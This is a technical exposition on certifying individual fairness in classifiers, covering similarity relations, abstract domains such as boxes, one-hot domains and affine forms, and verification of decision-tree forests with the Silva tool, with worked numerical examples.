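Suppose every feature follows an independent normal distribution and x is average in all of them. About 23.6% of people are within 0.3 standard deviations of x on any one feature. With six features, the share who are that close on all six is 0.236⁶, or about one in 5,800. A test set the size of Adult's would contain two or three such people, even before requiring them to match x on occupation, race and everything else. With 20 features, the share is below one in a trillion. Real features are correlated, which makes neighbours more common, but people who are unusual in several ways have fewer neighbours than an average person.

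Now suppose that a classifier adds up the 20 features with equal weights. A person who is 0.3 lower than x on each of them has a total that is 20 · 0.3 = 6 lower. The standard deviation of the total is √20 ≈ 4.5, so this person is 1.34 standard deviations below average, in the bottom 9% of the population. The two still count as similar under the noise relation and must receive the same label, even though the small differences together separate an ordinary applicant from a poor one. With n features the gap is 0.3 · √n standard deviations, so it grows as features are added even if the tolerance stays the same.

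One reply to the first worry is that a certificate is supposed to cover possible applicants as well as present ones. Even if nobody else is in the similar set, the proof shows that a rounding error or a trivial change in circumstances would not have reversed the decision, which an applicant might care about. But this protects against arbitrariness, and it is hard to call it equal treatment of similar people when the set contains no one else.

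The second worry calls for a different relation. An analyst could give each feature its own tolerance, or limit the total difference instead of each difference separately, for example by requiring Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ τ for some weights wᵢ. Reporting scores for several tolerances also helps, because readers who consider 0.3 too large can look up the score for 0.1.

Relations that check features one by one also leave out pairs of people who are alike overall. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who differ in almost everything a doctor would measure but may have a similar risk of stroke. None of the four relations would treat them as similar, at least with ordinary tolerances. A relation that did so would require someone to decide how much fitness offsets a given difference in age.

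### Who decides?

All of this assumes that somebody can say which differences matter, and people disagree about that. One answer is to make the decision public. Ruoss and colleagues assign it to a data regulator, who writes the similarity relation as a logical formula. The formula can combine comparisons between linear expressions using "and", "or" and "not", and can include conditions on categories. A person without mathematical training can read a formula of reasonable size and object to it, which is much harder with a relation encoded in the weights of a neural network.

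The formula can also express different ideas of fairness. For Law School, Ruoss and colleagues try a relation in which two students from different racial groups are similar if their grade ranks within their own groups differ by less than 24. Two such students may have very different grades, so someone who thinks grades measure merit will find this relation unfair. Others may prefer it to the other four because they think grades partly measure past disadvantage. Certification works the same way whichever view the relation reflects. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that even a diligent regulator may unconsciously build bias into the relation, and that treating everyone equally badly is compatible with individual fairness.

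The regulator is still mostly hypothetical, at least in the United States. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) report in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* that no state or federal statute or regulation has put individual fairness into operation, although the idea appears in courts' interpretations of the Constitution.

#### Asking people

Another option is to collect judgements about pairs and infer the relation from them. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) argues that some such input is necessary because learning a fairness metric from observed data alone is an ill-posed problem. The paper fits the metric to answers to queries, using a standard statistical model of comparisons. Pairs also make convenient survey questions. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) chose individual over group fairness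 for its survey partly because judging pairs requires less mathematical ability from participants.

Questions that are convenient to ask don't always get clear answers, however. Nguyen and colleagues showed 234 people 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The two defendants in each pair had similar criminal histories, but a classifier had rated one as low-risk and the other as high-risk. Some participants saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age group. Among participants who saw only the criminal histories, 54% of judgements were that the different ratings were fair. Most should have been "unfair" if people shared the basic intuition behind individual fairness and agreed that these defendants were similar. The share of "fair" judgements was 56% when participants also saw race, 54% with sex and 58% with age, and none of the differences was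 statistically significant.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similarity should take account of age and sex but ignore race. The votes alone don't support this, so the argument relies on other evidence, including legal considerations and the participants' written reasons. Of the 66 comments that mentioned age, 62% used it to defend the different ratings, often because a younger person has more time left to commit crimes. None of the 13 comments that mentioned race used it that way. The difference is suggestive, but 13 comments are few, and people may be reluctant to write that race influenced them. If the conclusion is right, it makes sense to test on Compas by varying race but not sex.

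Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, separates two questions that a single metric combines: which people are similar, and how far apart their scores may be. For the first, ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Compas defendants from each of two populations, African-American and Caucasian, without seeing race. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55 and 0.51 (0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement). Shah then fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the majority votes:

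$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{(x - x')^{\top} M (x - x')},$$

with two people counting as similar if d ≤ 1. The matrix M can let one difference offset another. For instance, let the two features be age and weight, and let M have 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Someone one unit older and one unit lighter than x is at distance √0.2 ≈ 0.45 and therefore similar, but someone one unit older and one unit heavier is at distance √3.8 ≈ 1.95 and not similar. A relation like this could put the young, obese patient and the old, fit one together.

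For the second question, 60 other respondents judged whether gaps between the risk scores of similar defendants were acceptable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median tolerance was 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents. Shah doesn't claim that the two populations differ, because a second way of summarising the answers gives an interval for the difference that includes zero. If they did, someone would have to decide whose tolerance applies, and Shah treats combining different communities' rules as a further normative choice.

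Shah also shows that limiting score gaps may achieve little. Moving every score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5 removed all observed violations but left every decision at a cut-off of 0.5 unchanged. Moving scores this way wouldn't help a model earn a certificate for labels, because its labels would stay the same.

#### Starting from the model

Yeom and Fredrikson start with a given model, compute the smallest metric under which it is fair, and then ask whether that metric is acceptable. They suspect that people find it easier to judge a proposed metric than to invent one. Since an unrestricted metric would just reproduce the model's behaviour, they search only among weighted Lᵖ metrics, which add up weighted powers of the differences in each feature and take the p-th root.

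For a linear regression with coefficients β₁, …, βₙ, the answer is unique:

$$D(x, x') = \sum_i |\beta_i| \, |x_i - x'_i|.$$

The model is fair under D because the gap between two predictions, |Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)|, is at most D, the sum of the absolute values of its terms. D is also the smallest weighted metric under which the model is fair. Whatever the sizes of the differences, we can choose their signs so that every term βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is positive. The prediction gap then equals D, so if a weighted metric assigned this pair a smaller distance, that distance would be less than the gap.

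The toy lender's score gives D = 2 · |difference in income| + |difference in debt|. Suppose the lender also subtracts 0.4 from the score of every woman. D then has a third term, which puts a man and a woman with the same finances 0.4 apart, as far apart as two men with equal debt whose incomes differ by 0.2 standard deviations. A reviewer can reject this metric without knowing the correct one. But proxies remain a problem. If the lender replaces the gender term with one for household role, the weight on gender becomes zero, and the reviewer has to notice the weight on household role.

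More complicated models have no such simple formula, so Yeom and Fredrikson choose a metric first and then modify the model to satisfy it. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise t to the input many times and records how often the original model f returns each label:

$$h(x)[y] = \Pr[f(x + t) = y].$$

For a weighted L² metric with weights wᵢ, the condition holds if t is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/(2πwᵢ) in feature i. With one feature, moving x by ε shifts the noise distribution by ε, which changes a label's probability by at most ε times the density's maximum. That maximum is √w for this variance, so the change is at most √w · ε, the distance between the two inputs. The argument doesn't depend on f, so the guarantee holds for any model f and all pairs of inputs. A computer can only estimate the probabilities by sampling. With 100,000 samples and two labels,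 the condition holds for a given pair up to an error of 0.01, except with probability 0.00018.

Yeom and Fredrikson tested this on neural networks for four datasets, with weights proportional to those of a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) trained on the same data. Networks smoothed with normally distributed noise were roughly as accurate as the logistic regression or better. This is weak evidence on three datasets, where the original networks were within 1.5 percentage points of the logistic regression anyway. The fourth, which involves detecting epileptic seizures from brain recordings, is more informative because logistic regression reached only 82.2% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for the original network. Smoothing for the L¹ or L² metric lowered the network's accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

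The guarantee covers only the probabilities. Choosing the most likely label brings back the cut-off, and Yeom and Fredrikson note that doing so is incompatible with the smoothed model's individual fairness. Taking the weights from a logistic regression also makes any prejudice the regression has learned from the data part of the definition of similarity, unless someone examines the weights and objects to them.

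### Questions to ask before fixing a relation

- **What is the worst pair that the relation declares similar?** For a numerical tolerance, this is usually a person and someone slightly worse off in every respect. If the people responsible for the decision wouldn't give these two the same label, the relation is too large.
- **How big is each tolerance in the feature's own unit?** Converting it catches misplaced decimal points, as well as tolerances too small to reach the next whole year or the next child.
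- **Can numerical and categorical changes happen together?** A formula settles this, while the name "combined" does not.
- **What else would be different if the sensitive attribute were different?** Every feature on that list either varies with the attribute or stays fixed, and someone should be able to justify the choice.
- **Does the column contain what its label suggests?** The "gender" of the German borrowers is a warning.
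- **Which pairs deserve equal treatment but fall outside the relation?** No certificate will reveal a classifier's unfairness to them.
- **Who chose the relation, and had they already seen the scores?** By anti-monotonicity, anyone can raise a classifier's score by shrinking S, without changing a single decision.

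## Representing the set of similar individuals

After choosing a relation S, the analyst has to pass the similar set P_S(x) to the analysis as an abstract value a. For a sound result, γ(a) must contain all of P_S(x). The representation is exact if the two sets are equal. If γ(a) is larger, false alarms can come from the extra inputs, which include people who aren't similar to x and feature vectors that can't describe anyone.

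### Numerical tolerances

For the noise relation, each feature in N gets the interval [xᵢ − τ, xᵢ + τ] and every other feature gets [xᵢ, xᵢ]. The resulting box contains exactly the similar people if every value in every interval is possible.

An interval can include impossible values. For example, an applicant with no children gets an interval that starts below zero. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, avoid this for features that run from 0 to 1 by cutting the interval off at the end of the feature's range. Their software also rounds every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up, because ordinary rounding could exclude a legitimate value from the box and make the analysis unsound.

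Intervals can also cause false alarms when a feature takes only whole-number values. With the tolerance of 3.95 years on Adult, a 35-year-old gets the interval [31.05, 38.95], while the similar people in the census have whole ages from 32 to 38. If a decision tree changes its label only at 38.5, it gives all these people the same label, but the analysis reports a violation because the box also contains ages like 38.7. Rounding the endpoints inwards to [32, 38] removes this false alarm. However, the box still contains ages like 35.2, which a forest with one split at 35 and another at 35.5 may classify differently from every whole age. An exact representation therefore has to record that age is a whole number.

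### Why boxes fail on categories

The categorical relation lets a sensitive attribute take any value, so each of its one-hot bits can be 0 or 1. The smallest box that allows this gives every bit the interval [0, 1]. Ranzato and colleagues show the problem this causes, using a forest of two trees and a feature "colour" whose values are white and black. The first tree votes for label A if the white bit is above 0.5 and for B otherwise. The second votes for B if the black bit is above 0.5 and for A otherwise. A white person, with bits (1, 0), gets A from both trees. The box also contains (0, 0), which is neither white nor black and so can't describe a real person. For that input, the first tree votes for B and the second for A, so the analysis reports the forest as unfair to white people.

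As printed, however, the example isn't a false alarm. A black person, with bits (0, 1), gets B from both trees, so the forest really does discriminate by colour, and only the counterexample is unreal. Swapping the two labels in the second tree produces the intended effect:

| Bits (white, black) | Describes | First tree | Second tree, swapped | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | a white person | A | B | tie |
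| (0, 1) | a black person | B | A | tie |
| (0, 0) | nobody | B | B | B |
| (1, 1) | nobody | A | A | A |

White and black people now get the same outcome, a tie, so the forest is fair under the categorical relation. The box analysis still includes (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it cannot certify the forest. The example also works without ties. If we add a third tree that always votes for A, both real people get A by two votes to one, while (0, 0) gets B.

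Giving each bit a smaller tolerance doesn't help. Switching categories changes two bits by 1 each, so with any tolerance below 1 the box contains no other category. It still contains many points that don't correspond to any category. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a tolerance of 0.9 on each bit would make a person of the first race similar to someone with the bits [0.9, 0.9, …, 0.9].

The simplest solution is to run the analysis once for each category, with the bits set to that category's values. This works well for gender, but N categorical features with V values each have V^N combinations, so three features with five values each require 125 runs per person.

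### A reduced product for trees

Ranzato and colleagues instead add two constraints to the box for each categorical feature:

- each bit is 0 or 1, with nothing in between;
- the bits sum to 1.

Boxes and constraints on bits are two abstract domains. A product of them represents the set of inputs that lie in the box and also satisfy the bit constraints. The product is "reduced" if the analysis also uses the box to make the bit constraints more precise, and vice versa.

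In the swapped forest, suppose the analysis follows the first tree's branch for a white bit of at most 0.5, where the tree votes for B. The box component now has the white bit in [0, 0.5]. The first constraint narrows this to 0, and the second then forces the black bit to be 1, so the second tree votes for A and the result is a tie. On the other branch, the white bit is 1 and the black bit is 0, so the first tree votes for A and the second for B, which is also a tie. Since both branches end in a tie, the analysis certifies the forest.

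Both constraints are necessary. If the bits didn't have to sum to 1, (0, 0) would be allowed again. If they didn't each have to be 0 or 1, they could be (0.5, 0.5), which sums to 1 but follows the same branches as (0, 0). Ruoss and colleagues nevertheless drop the 0-or-1 constraint when they train neural networks. At each step of their search for violations, they let the bits take any values between 0 and 1 and rescale them to sum to 1. This is harmless if the score is linear in the bits, because the score of a mixture is then an average of the scores of real categories and can't be more extreme than all of them. In a tree, the score of a mixture need not fall within the range of those scores.

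Except for the restriction of some features to whole numbers, the reduced product exactly represents the noise relation, the categorical relation, and S_both, which allows both kinds of change at once. Methods that look for counterexamples need the same constraints. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) uses a constraint solver to find pairs of people who differ only in protected attributes but get different labels. It restricts whole-number features to a finite list of values and requires exactly one bit per categorical feature to be 1, since otherwise the solver may return a "person" outside the real data domain.

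### A one-hot domain for arithmetic

Unlike a tree, which only compares the bits with thresholds, a support vector machine calculates with them. After the first multiplication, the numbers are no longer 0 or 1 and no longer sum to 1, so the two constraints stop being useful. Pal and colleagues designed a domain that keeps the information through the calculation. For each bit, it stores the number's current value if the bit was originally 0 (false) and its current value if the bit was originally 1 (true). Each of these two entries is a constant, ⊥ for "impossible", or ⊤ for "any value".

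Write the pair for bit i as (aᵢ^f, aᵢ^t). If all the entries are constants or ⊥, the abstract value stands for the set

$$\gamma(a) = \bigcup_{i} \{ v \mid v_i = a_i^{t},\ v_j = a_j^{f} \text{ for all } j \ne i \}.$$

Each category i contributes the combination of the "true" entry for its own bit and the "false" entries for all the others, unless one of those entries is ⊥. With the colours red, green and blue, the set {red, green} becomes ((0, 1), (0, 1), (0, ⊥)). Red gives (1, 0, 0), green gives (0, 1, 0), and blue is excluded because its "true" entry is ⊥. The smallest box around the same two colours is [0, 1] × [0, 1] × [0, 0], which also contains (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0.4, 0.8, 0).

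Pal and colleagues prove that, for every set of valid one-hot vectors of a feature, some abstract value represents exactly that set. This is possible because a category determines all of its bits, so recording which categories are allowed is enough.

To apply a function to every component, the analysis applies it to both entries of each pair. Pal and colleagues work through f(x) = x² − 3x + 1, a calculation of the kind that arises in a support vector machine of degree two. Since f(0) = 1 and f(1) = −1, the value for {red, green} becomes ((1, −1), (1, −1), (1, ⊥)). It stands for the two vectors (−1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), which are exactly the results of applying f to red and to green. With boxes, each of the first two components is

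$$[0,1]^2 - 3 \cdot [0,1] + 1 = [0,1] + [-3,0] + [1,1] = [-2, 2].$$

The interval [−2, 2] is too wide for two reasons. If x could take any value in [0, 1], f(x) would range over [−1, 1], so half of the width comes from treating x² and −3x as if they could vary independently. The other half comes from including the values between the two possible ones, which never occur. The box also doesn't record how the components are related, so it includes (1, 1, 1), which doesn't represent any colour.

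The one-hot domain stays exact through any sequence of functions of this kind, as long as no entry is ⊤. For N features with V values each, it needs on the order of NV pairs, compared with V^N combinations of categories. For three features with five values each, that is 15 pairs instead of 125 combinations. However, because the domain lists each feature's allowed categories separately, it can't represent how one feature's category depends on another's.

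Pal and colleagues also lose exactness at the end of the calculation, because they convert the one-hot value back into a box before adding up the contributions of the bits. In their example, the pairs (2, −1), (3, ⊥) and (3, 2) stand for the vectors (−1, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 2), whose components sum to 5 and 7. The box around these vectors is [−1, 2] × [3, 3] × [2, 3], and adding its intervals gives [4, 8]. The score is still positive here, but a closer case could fail only because of this imprecision. For a linear score, the conversion loses all the precision the domain had gained, since a bit with weight w contributes either 0 or w, and the box turns this into the same interval as plain interval arithmetic.

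The analysis could probably avoid this loss by adding up the "false" entries, here 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, and then replacing one of them at a time with its "true" entry. Red gives 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 and blue gives 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, which are the exact sums. This adds one subtraction and one addition per category.

### Affine forms

The dependency problem affects numerical features too, in products as well as in sums and differences. For x in [−c, c], the product rule gives x · x the range [−c², c²], although a square is never negative.

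Affine forms give each feature a symbol that the analysis carries through the calculation. A feature in [l, u] becomes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{l+u}{2} + \frac{u-l}{2}\,\epsilon_x, \qquad \epsilon_x \in [-1, 1].$$

The interval [−c, c] becomes 0 + cε, and subtracting this from itself leaves 0. In general, an affine form is a constant plus a multiple of each symbol, a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + aₖεₖ. Its range is a₀ ± (|a₁| + … + |aₖ|). Adding two forms adds their coefficients, and multiplying a form by a constant multiplies every coefficient by that constant.

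The lender who computes 3 · income − income − debt shows the effect. For the applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2, and a tolerance of 0.3, income becomes 0.8 + 0.3ε₁ and debt 0.2 + 0.3ε₂. The calculation runs:

- 3 · income = 2.4 + 0.9ε₁
- subtracting income gives 1.6 + 0.6ε₁
- subtracting debt gives 1.4 + 0.6ε₁ − 0.3ε₂

The exact range is 1.4 ± 0.9, or [0.5, 2.3], which is entirely positive. Interval arithmetic gave [−0.1, 2.9] for the same program, which includes negative values, so it couldn't certify the applicant.

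This requires a slightly different notion of soundness. An affine calculation is sound if, for every choice of values for the symbols, the final form covers the result the program would compute for those values. By this definition, 0 is a correct answer for x − x, though it would be wrong if the two arguments could vary independently. This is the right requirement for a classifier because all the terms in a score describe the same person.

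#### Zonotopes

Affine forms that share symbols together describe a zonotope, a convex shape with flat sides that is symmetric about its centre. The forms for income and 3 · income both contain the symbol ε₁, so their zonotope is a line segment, whereas a box would be a rectangle.

Zonotopes can also represent some similarity relations that boxes can't. Suppose two applicants are similar if their differences in income and debt add up to at most 0.3. Around the second applicant, with income 0.4 and debt 0.1, the similar set is a diamond, which the following forms represent exactly:

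$$\text{income} = 0.4 + 0.15\epsilon_1 + 0.15\epsilon_2, \qquad \text{debt} = 0.1 + 0.15\epsilon_1 - 0.15\epsilon_2.$$

The score 2 · income − debt is then 0.7 + 0.15ε₁ + 0.45ε₂, with range [0.1, 1.3], so the lender is fair to this applicant. The smallest box around the diamond allows both differences to reach 0.3 at once, so its score range, [−0.2, 1.6], includes refusals. With three or more features, the set of similar individuals has triangular faces, which no zonotope has, so a zonotope that covers the set must also include some people outside it.

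#### Multiplication

The product of two affine forms contains products of symbols, so it is generally not an affine form. The usual solution is to bound the awkward part and replace it with a new symbol. For instance,

$$(1 + 2\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)^2 = 1 + 4\epsilon_1 - 2\epsilon_2 + (2\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)^2.$$

The last square lies between 0 and 9, so the analysis writes it as 4.5 + 4.5ε_r and gets 5.5 + 4ε₁ − 2ε₂ + 4.5ε_r. A support vector machine may need such a step for each of thousands of training examples, and each step would add a new symbol. Ranzato and Zanella therefore use reduced affine forms, which keep one symbol for each feature and a single symbol ε_r for all the accumulated error. On a toy support vector machine with four support vectors, interval arithmetic bounds the score between about −9.2 and 12.7, while the reduced affine form stays above zero, which proves that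 the label can't change.

The accumulated error has to obey a rule. Errors from different multiplications are unrelated, so their sizes always add up, even when the program subtracts one product from the other. A worked example in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* breaks this rule. It takes the expression

$$(1 + 2x_1 - x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(2 + x_1 + x_2)^2$$

with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The second part becomes −1.5 − ε₁ − ε₂ − 0.5ε_r. The printed calculation combines the two error terms into 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 and arrives at the range [−6, 14]. But at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 the expression equals 16 − 1 = 15, which is outside that range. Adding the sizes gives 4 + 3ε₁ − 3ε₂ + 5ε_r and the sound range [−7, 15]. This looks like a slip in the example and not in the method, since the same paper adds up the sizes in its calculation for the toy machine. Still, a certificate from an analysis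 that really worked like this could be false.

Interval arithmetic gives [−4, 16], so each method has one tighter endpoint, and the corrected example still shows that neither is always preferable. The software runs both and keeps the intersection, which here is [−4, 15].

### Relations in several pieces

Some sets of similar individuals can't be represented by a single abstract value without including individuals outside the set. The analyst can then use the rule for unions of relations to certify such a set piece by piece.

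Under the conditional relation, two similar people must be on the same side of the threshold, so only one of the relation's two pieces contains anyone similar to a given person. With the threshold and tolerances for Adult, the interval for a 36-year-old is [33.37, 38.63], which the analyst cuts off at 37 to give [33.37, 37]. The interval for a 38-year-old is (37, 43.26]. Because this second interval excludes 37, Ranzato and colleagues allow boxes that leave out an endpoint.

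The union of the noise and categorical relations needs two analyses, one for a box in which only the numerical features vary and one for the piece in which only gender varies. The smallest single value of the reduced product that contains both pieces lets everything vary at once, so it represents S_both rather than the union. Analysing that value would raise a false alarm for the man who would still get the loan with a lower income or a different gender, but not with both.

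Pieces can also link features that the one-hot domain treats separately. To make the household role change along with gender, an analyst can use one piece for men with the role "husband" and another for women with the role "wife". The Law School relation that compares grade ranks within racial groups has one piece for each group. Because the student's own rank is known, the ranks close enough to it correspond to an ordinary interval of grades in each of the other groups.

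A relation that combines ten independent either-or conditions may have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, so it makes sense to first try one larger abstract value that covers them all. If the analysis proves that the classifier gives everyone in it the same label, no splitting is necessary. Otherwise, the analyst can split the set and check the pieces one at a time, stopping if one yields a real counterexample.

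## Certifying decision trees and forests

After computing an abstract value for the similar set, the analyst runs the classifier on it. This is easiest with decision trees. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold, for example "age at most 42.5", and the result determines which branch a person follows. The path ends at a leaf, which stores a label or the share of each label among the training examples that reached it. Everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same label, so to certify a person it is enough to find the leaves that similar people can reach.

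Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, present Silva, a tool that verifies the stability of single decision trees and forests. Ranzato and colleagues reused Silva to certify individual fairness.

### A single tree

For each leaf, Silva collects the conditions on the path to it. For example, the conditions x₁ ≤ 2, x₁ > −1 and x₂ ≤ −1 describe a box with x₁ in (−1, 2] and x₂ in (−∞, −1]. Silva intersects this box with the similar set. If the similar set is the box x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, the intersection has x₁ in (−1, 0] and x₂ in (−∞, −1], so similar people can reach the leaf. If the interval for any feature were empty, Silva would rule the leaf out. It then gathers the labels of all reachable leaves and certifies the person if their own label is the only one.

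For splits of the form "feature at most k", no step loses precision. A threshold k inside a feature's interval [l, u] divides the box into two smaller boxes, one with the interval [l, k] and the other with (k, u]. When the intersection with a leaf's box has a non-empty interval for every feature, any choice of values from these intervals is a concrete input that reaches the leaf. Every label that Silva gathers therefore belongs to some input in the similar set. The dependency problem doesn't arise, because a tree only compares features with thresholds and never adds them up.

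The same holds for categories in the reduced product. A split on a one-hot bit either selects one category or rules it out, and the reduced product can represent any set of remaining categories by fixing the bits of the excluded categories at 0.

Other kinds of split do not always divide a box into two boxes. For example, a node that tests whether income minus debt is at most zero cuts a box diagonally. For such trees, Ranzato and Zanella suggest octagons, an abstract domain that bounds the sums and differences of pairs of features as well as each feature on its own.

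The shape of the similar set matters too. Suppose it is the line x₁ + x₂ = 4. No point on this line reaches the leaf above, which requires x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ at most −1, because the sum would then be at most 1. A test that checks one feature at a time would still mark the leaf as reachable, because some points on the line meet the first condition and others meet the second.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, handle sets of similar inputs such as the diamond around an applicant by measuring distances instead. In one pass through the tree, they find the smallest change to each feature that would take x to each leaf with a different label, combine the changes into one distance per leaf, and compare it with the tolerance. For example, the applicant with income 0.4 and debt 0.1 would reach a leaf that requires income of at most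 0.2 and debt above 0.3 if income changed by 0.2 and debt by slightly more than 0.2. Both changes fit within a box with tolerance 0.3, but they total more than 0.4, so the leaf is outside a diamond with the same tolerance.

For more complicated similarity relations, Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, translate the tree into a program of nested if-statements. They write a second program that generates the permitted changes, and analyse both with a general-purpose tool. In their example, lowering the first feature by up to 1 uses 5 units of a total budget of 10, and raising the second by up to 1 uses 4. Each rule applies only while its feature lies in a given range. They had attackers in mind, but a regulator could use the same format to define similar people, allowing a larger difference in one feature when other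 features differ less. The analysis can raise false alarms, but its estimated error rate under attack was at most 0.02 above the true rate wherever they could compute the true rate.

### Three trees and a vote

In a forest, several trees judge the same person and the majority decides. Consider a lender with three trees:

- Tree 1 denies the loan if age is at most 35.5, and otherwise approves it.
- Tree 2 approves if age is at most 42.5. Above that, it denies women and approves men.
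- Tree 3 approves if age is at most 41.5, and otherwise denies.

A man aged 40 applies, and all three trees approve him. With the tolerance of 3.95 years from the Adult experiments, similar people have ages in [36.05, 43.95]. If only his age varies, Trees 1 and 2 still approve him, so he gets the loan whatever Tree 3 outputs. If only his gender changes, all three trees approve the resulting woman of 40. So the lender is fair to him under the noise relation, the categorical relation, and their union. But if both age and gender can change at once, the similar set includes a woman of 43. Tree 1 approves her but Trees 2 and 3 deny her, so she doesn't get the loan.

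To find such cases, Silva treats the forest as one large tree. It stacks the trees by putting a copy of Tree 2 at each leaf of Tree 1, and then a copy of Tree 3 at each leaf of the result. Each path now carries conditions from all three trees and ends with three votes. The stacked tree has 2 · 3 · 2 = 12 leaves, and the similar set with both changes allowed reaches four of them:

| Age | Gender | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Majority |
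|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36.05 to 41.5 | any | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| above 41.5, up to 42.5 | any | approve | approve | deny | approve |
| above 42.5, up to 43.95 | man | approve | approve | deny | approve |
| above 42.5, up to 43.95 | woman | approve | deny | deny | deny |

The last row is a box that consists entirely of counterexamples. Silva reports such a box when it finds one, which is more useful to an auditor than a single point because it shows who is affected. If ages are whole numbers, this box contains exactly the women aged 43.

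### Why the trees cannot be analysed separately

Analysing each tree separately and then counting the votes would take much less computation. This works for the man above under the noise relation, since two of the three trees approve everyone in his similar set. We can then add two more trees without changing any of the forest's decisions. Tree 4 approves if age is at most 40.5 and otherwise denies, and Tree 5 does the opposite, so their votes always cancel.

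However, when the trees are analysed separately, Trees 3, 4 and 5 can each deny someone in the man's similar set. That leaves only two certain approvals out of five, so the analysis can't certify him. For all three trees to deny the same person, that person would have to be both over 40.5 and not over 40.5. The failure is therefore a false alarm, caused again by the dependency problem, this time between trees.

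Calzavara and colleagues use a similar example to motivate a special class of forests. They require any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees to be more than twice the tolerance apart, so that no one's range of values can cross both. A verifier can then combine the results for separate trees exactly, and verification is fast. With a tolerance of 3.95 years, age thresholds in different trees must be more than 7.9 years apart, but those in Trees 2 and 3 are only one year apart. Ordinary training doesn't produce such forests. In the random forests they trained with a standard library, every pair of trees violated the condition.

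Verification has been proved NP-complete for forests in general, although the time to verify a single tree grows only in proportion to its size. An algorithm that was fast on every forest would therefore also provide fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm exists. A verifier can still be fast for most of the forests and people it is applied to in practice.

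### Searching the stacked tree

The number of leaves in the stacked tree is the product of the leaf counts of the separate trees. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, which uses the same division into boxes to study fairness over all inputs, gives a small example with 3 · 4 · 2 = 24 combinations of leaves. With 25 trees of 32 leaves each, there are 32²⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁷, combinations. Most are contradictory or lie outside the similar set, and Silva explores only the necessary part of the stacked tree.

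Silva starts with the entire similar set as one piece and runs a quick check, the separate analysis just described. For each label, the check adds up the fewest and most votes that the trees could give it. It discards a label if another label's minimum is higher than its maximum. If only the applicant's own label is left, Silva is done with the piece. If the applicant's label has been discarded, everyone in the piece is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, Silva cuts the piece along the leaves of the next tree and checks the parts.

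For the man of 40 and the five trees, with only age varying, the search runs as follows:

1. The first check finds between two and five approvals and between zero and three denials, which settles nothing.
2. Tree 1 has only one reachable leaf, so it doesn't cut the piece. Tree 2 cuts it at 42.5.
3. Above 42.5, Trees 3 and 4 deny and the other three approve, so this part is finished. The part below is still undecided, and Tree 3 cuts it at 41.5.
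4. Up to 41.5, Trees 1, 2 and 3 all approve, which is a majority whatever the other two do. Between 41.5 and 42.5, three trees approve and two deny.

Silva has now certified the man using three pieces, without cutting at 40.5. In a forest with dozens of trees, each piece that the quick check settles early can avoid checking a huge number of combinations.

If the search does go through all the trees, every remaining piece lies within a single leaf of each tree, and the vote count is no longer uncertain. This is why Ranzato and Zanella can prove that the method is exact for forests as well. (Their printed pseudocode replaces a piece with the full boxes of the reachable leaves, which may extend beyond the piece. The proof needs the intersections with the piece, as in the steps above.)

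Silva uses a best-first search, which always continues with the piece that a heuristic rates most likely to contain a differently labelled input. This can save time when the forest treats a person unfairly, because Silva may find a counterexample early. The order makes no difference when the forest treats the person fairly, since Silva then has to settle every piece.

#### Ties and voting rules

Silva represents a tie as a set of two labels, so it can call a forest stable even if the forest's predictions vary across the region. Ranzato and Zanella call a forest stable if the set of all labels that occur in the region is the same as the set of labels of x. Suppose there are only two labels and x is a tie between them. Every possible outcome is then within the set, and the published algorithm declares the forest stable without examining any tree. Individual fairness, as Ranzato and colleagues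 later defined it, would require every similar person to get a tie too. Treating a tie as a third outcome would fix this. The effect is probably small in the experiments with random forests, because the forest sizes searched started at 5 trees and increased in steps of 10. These sizes are all odd, so a tie can hardly occur unless the training examples in some leaf are evenly split.

The verifier also has to use the same voting rule as the forest, or its certificate will apply to a different classifier. By default, abstract-machine-learning's public code repository *Silva* (2019) gives each tree one vote for its most common label. The scikit-learn library, which Ranzato and colleagues used for training, instead averages the shares stored in the leaves. If three leaves have approval shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the votes are two to one in favour, but the average is 0.43 and the applicant is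 denied. Silva supports both rules.

### How long it takes

Ranzato and Zanella tested Silva on Sensorless, a dataset of measurements from electric motors, with each of the 48 features allowed to vary by 1% of its range. For random forests with a maximum depth of 10, checking 10,000 test inputs took 20 seconds with 20 trees, 63 seconds with 25, 213 with 30 and 833 with 35. Every five additional trees multiplied the time by between three and four. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also reports exponential growth with model size, in experiments on other datasets.

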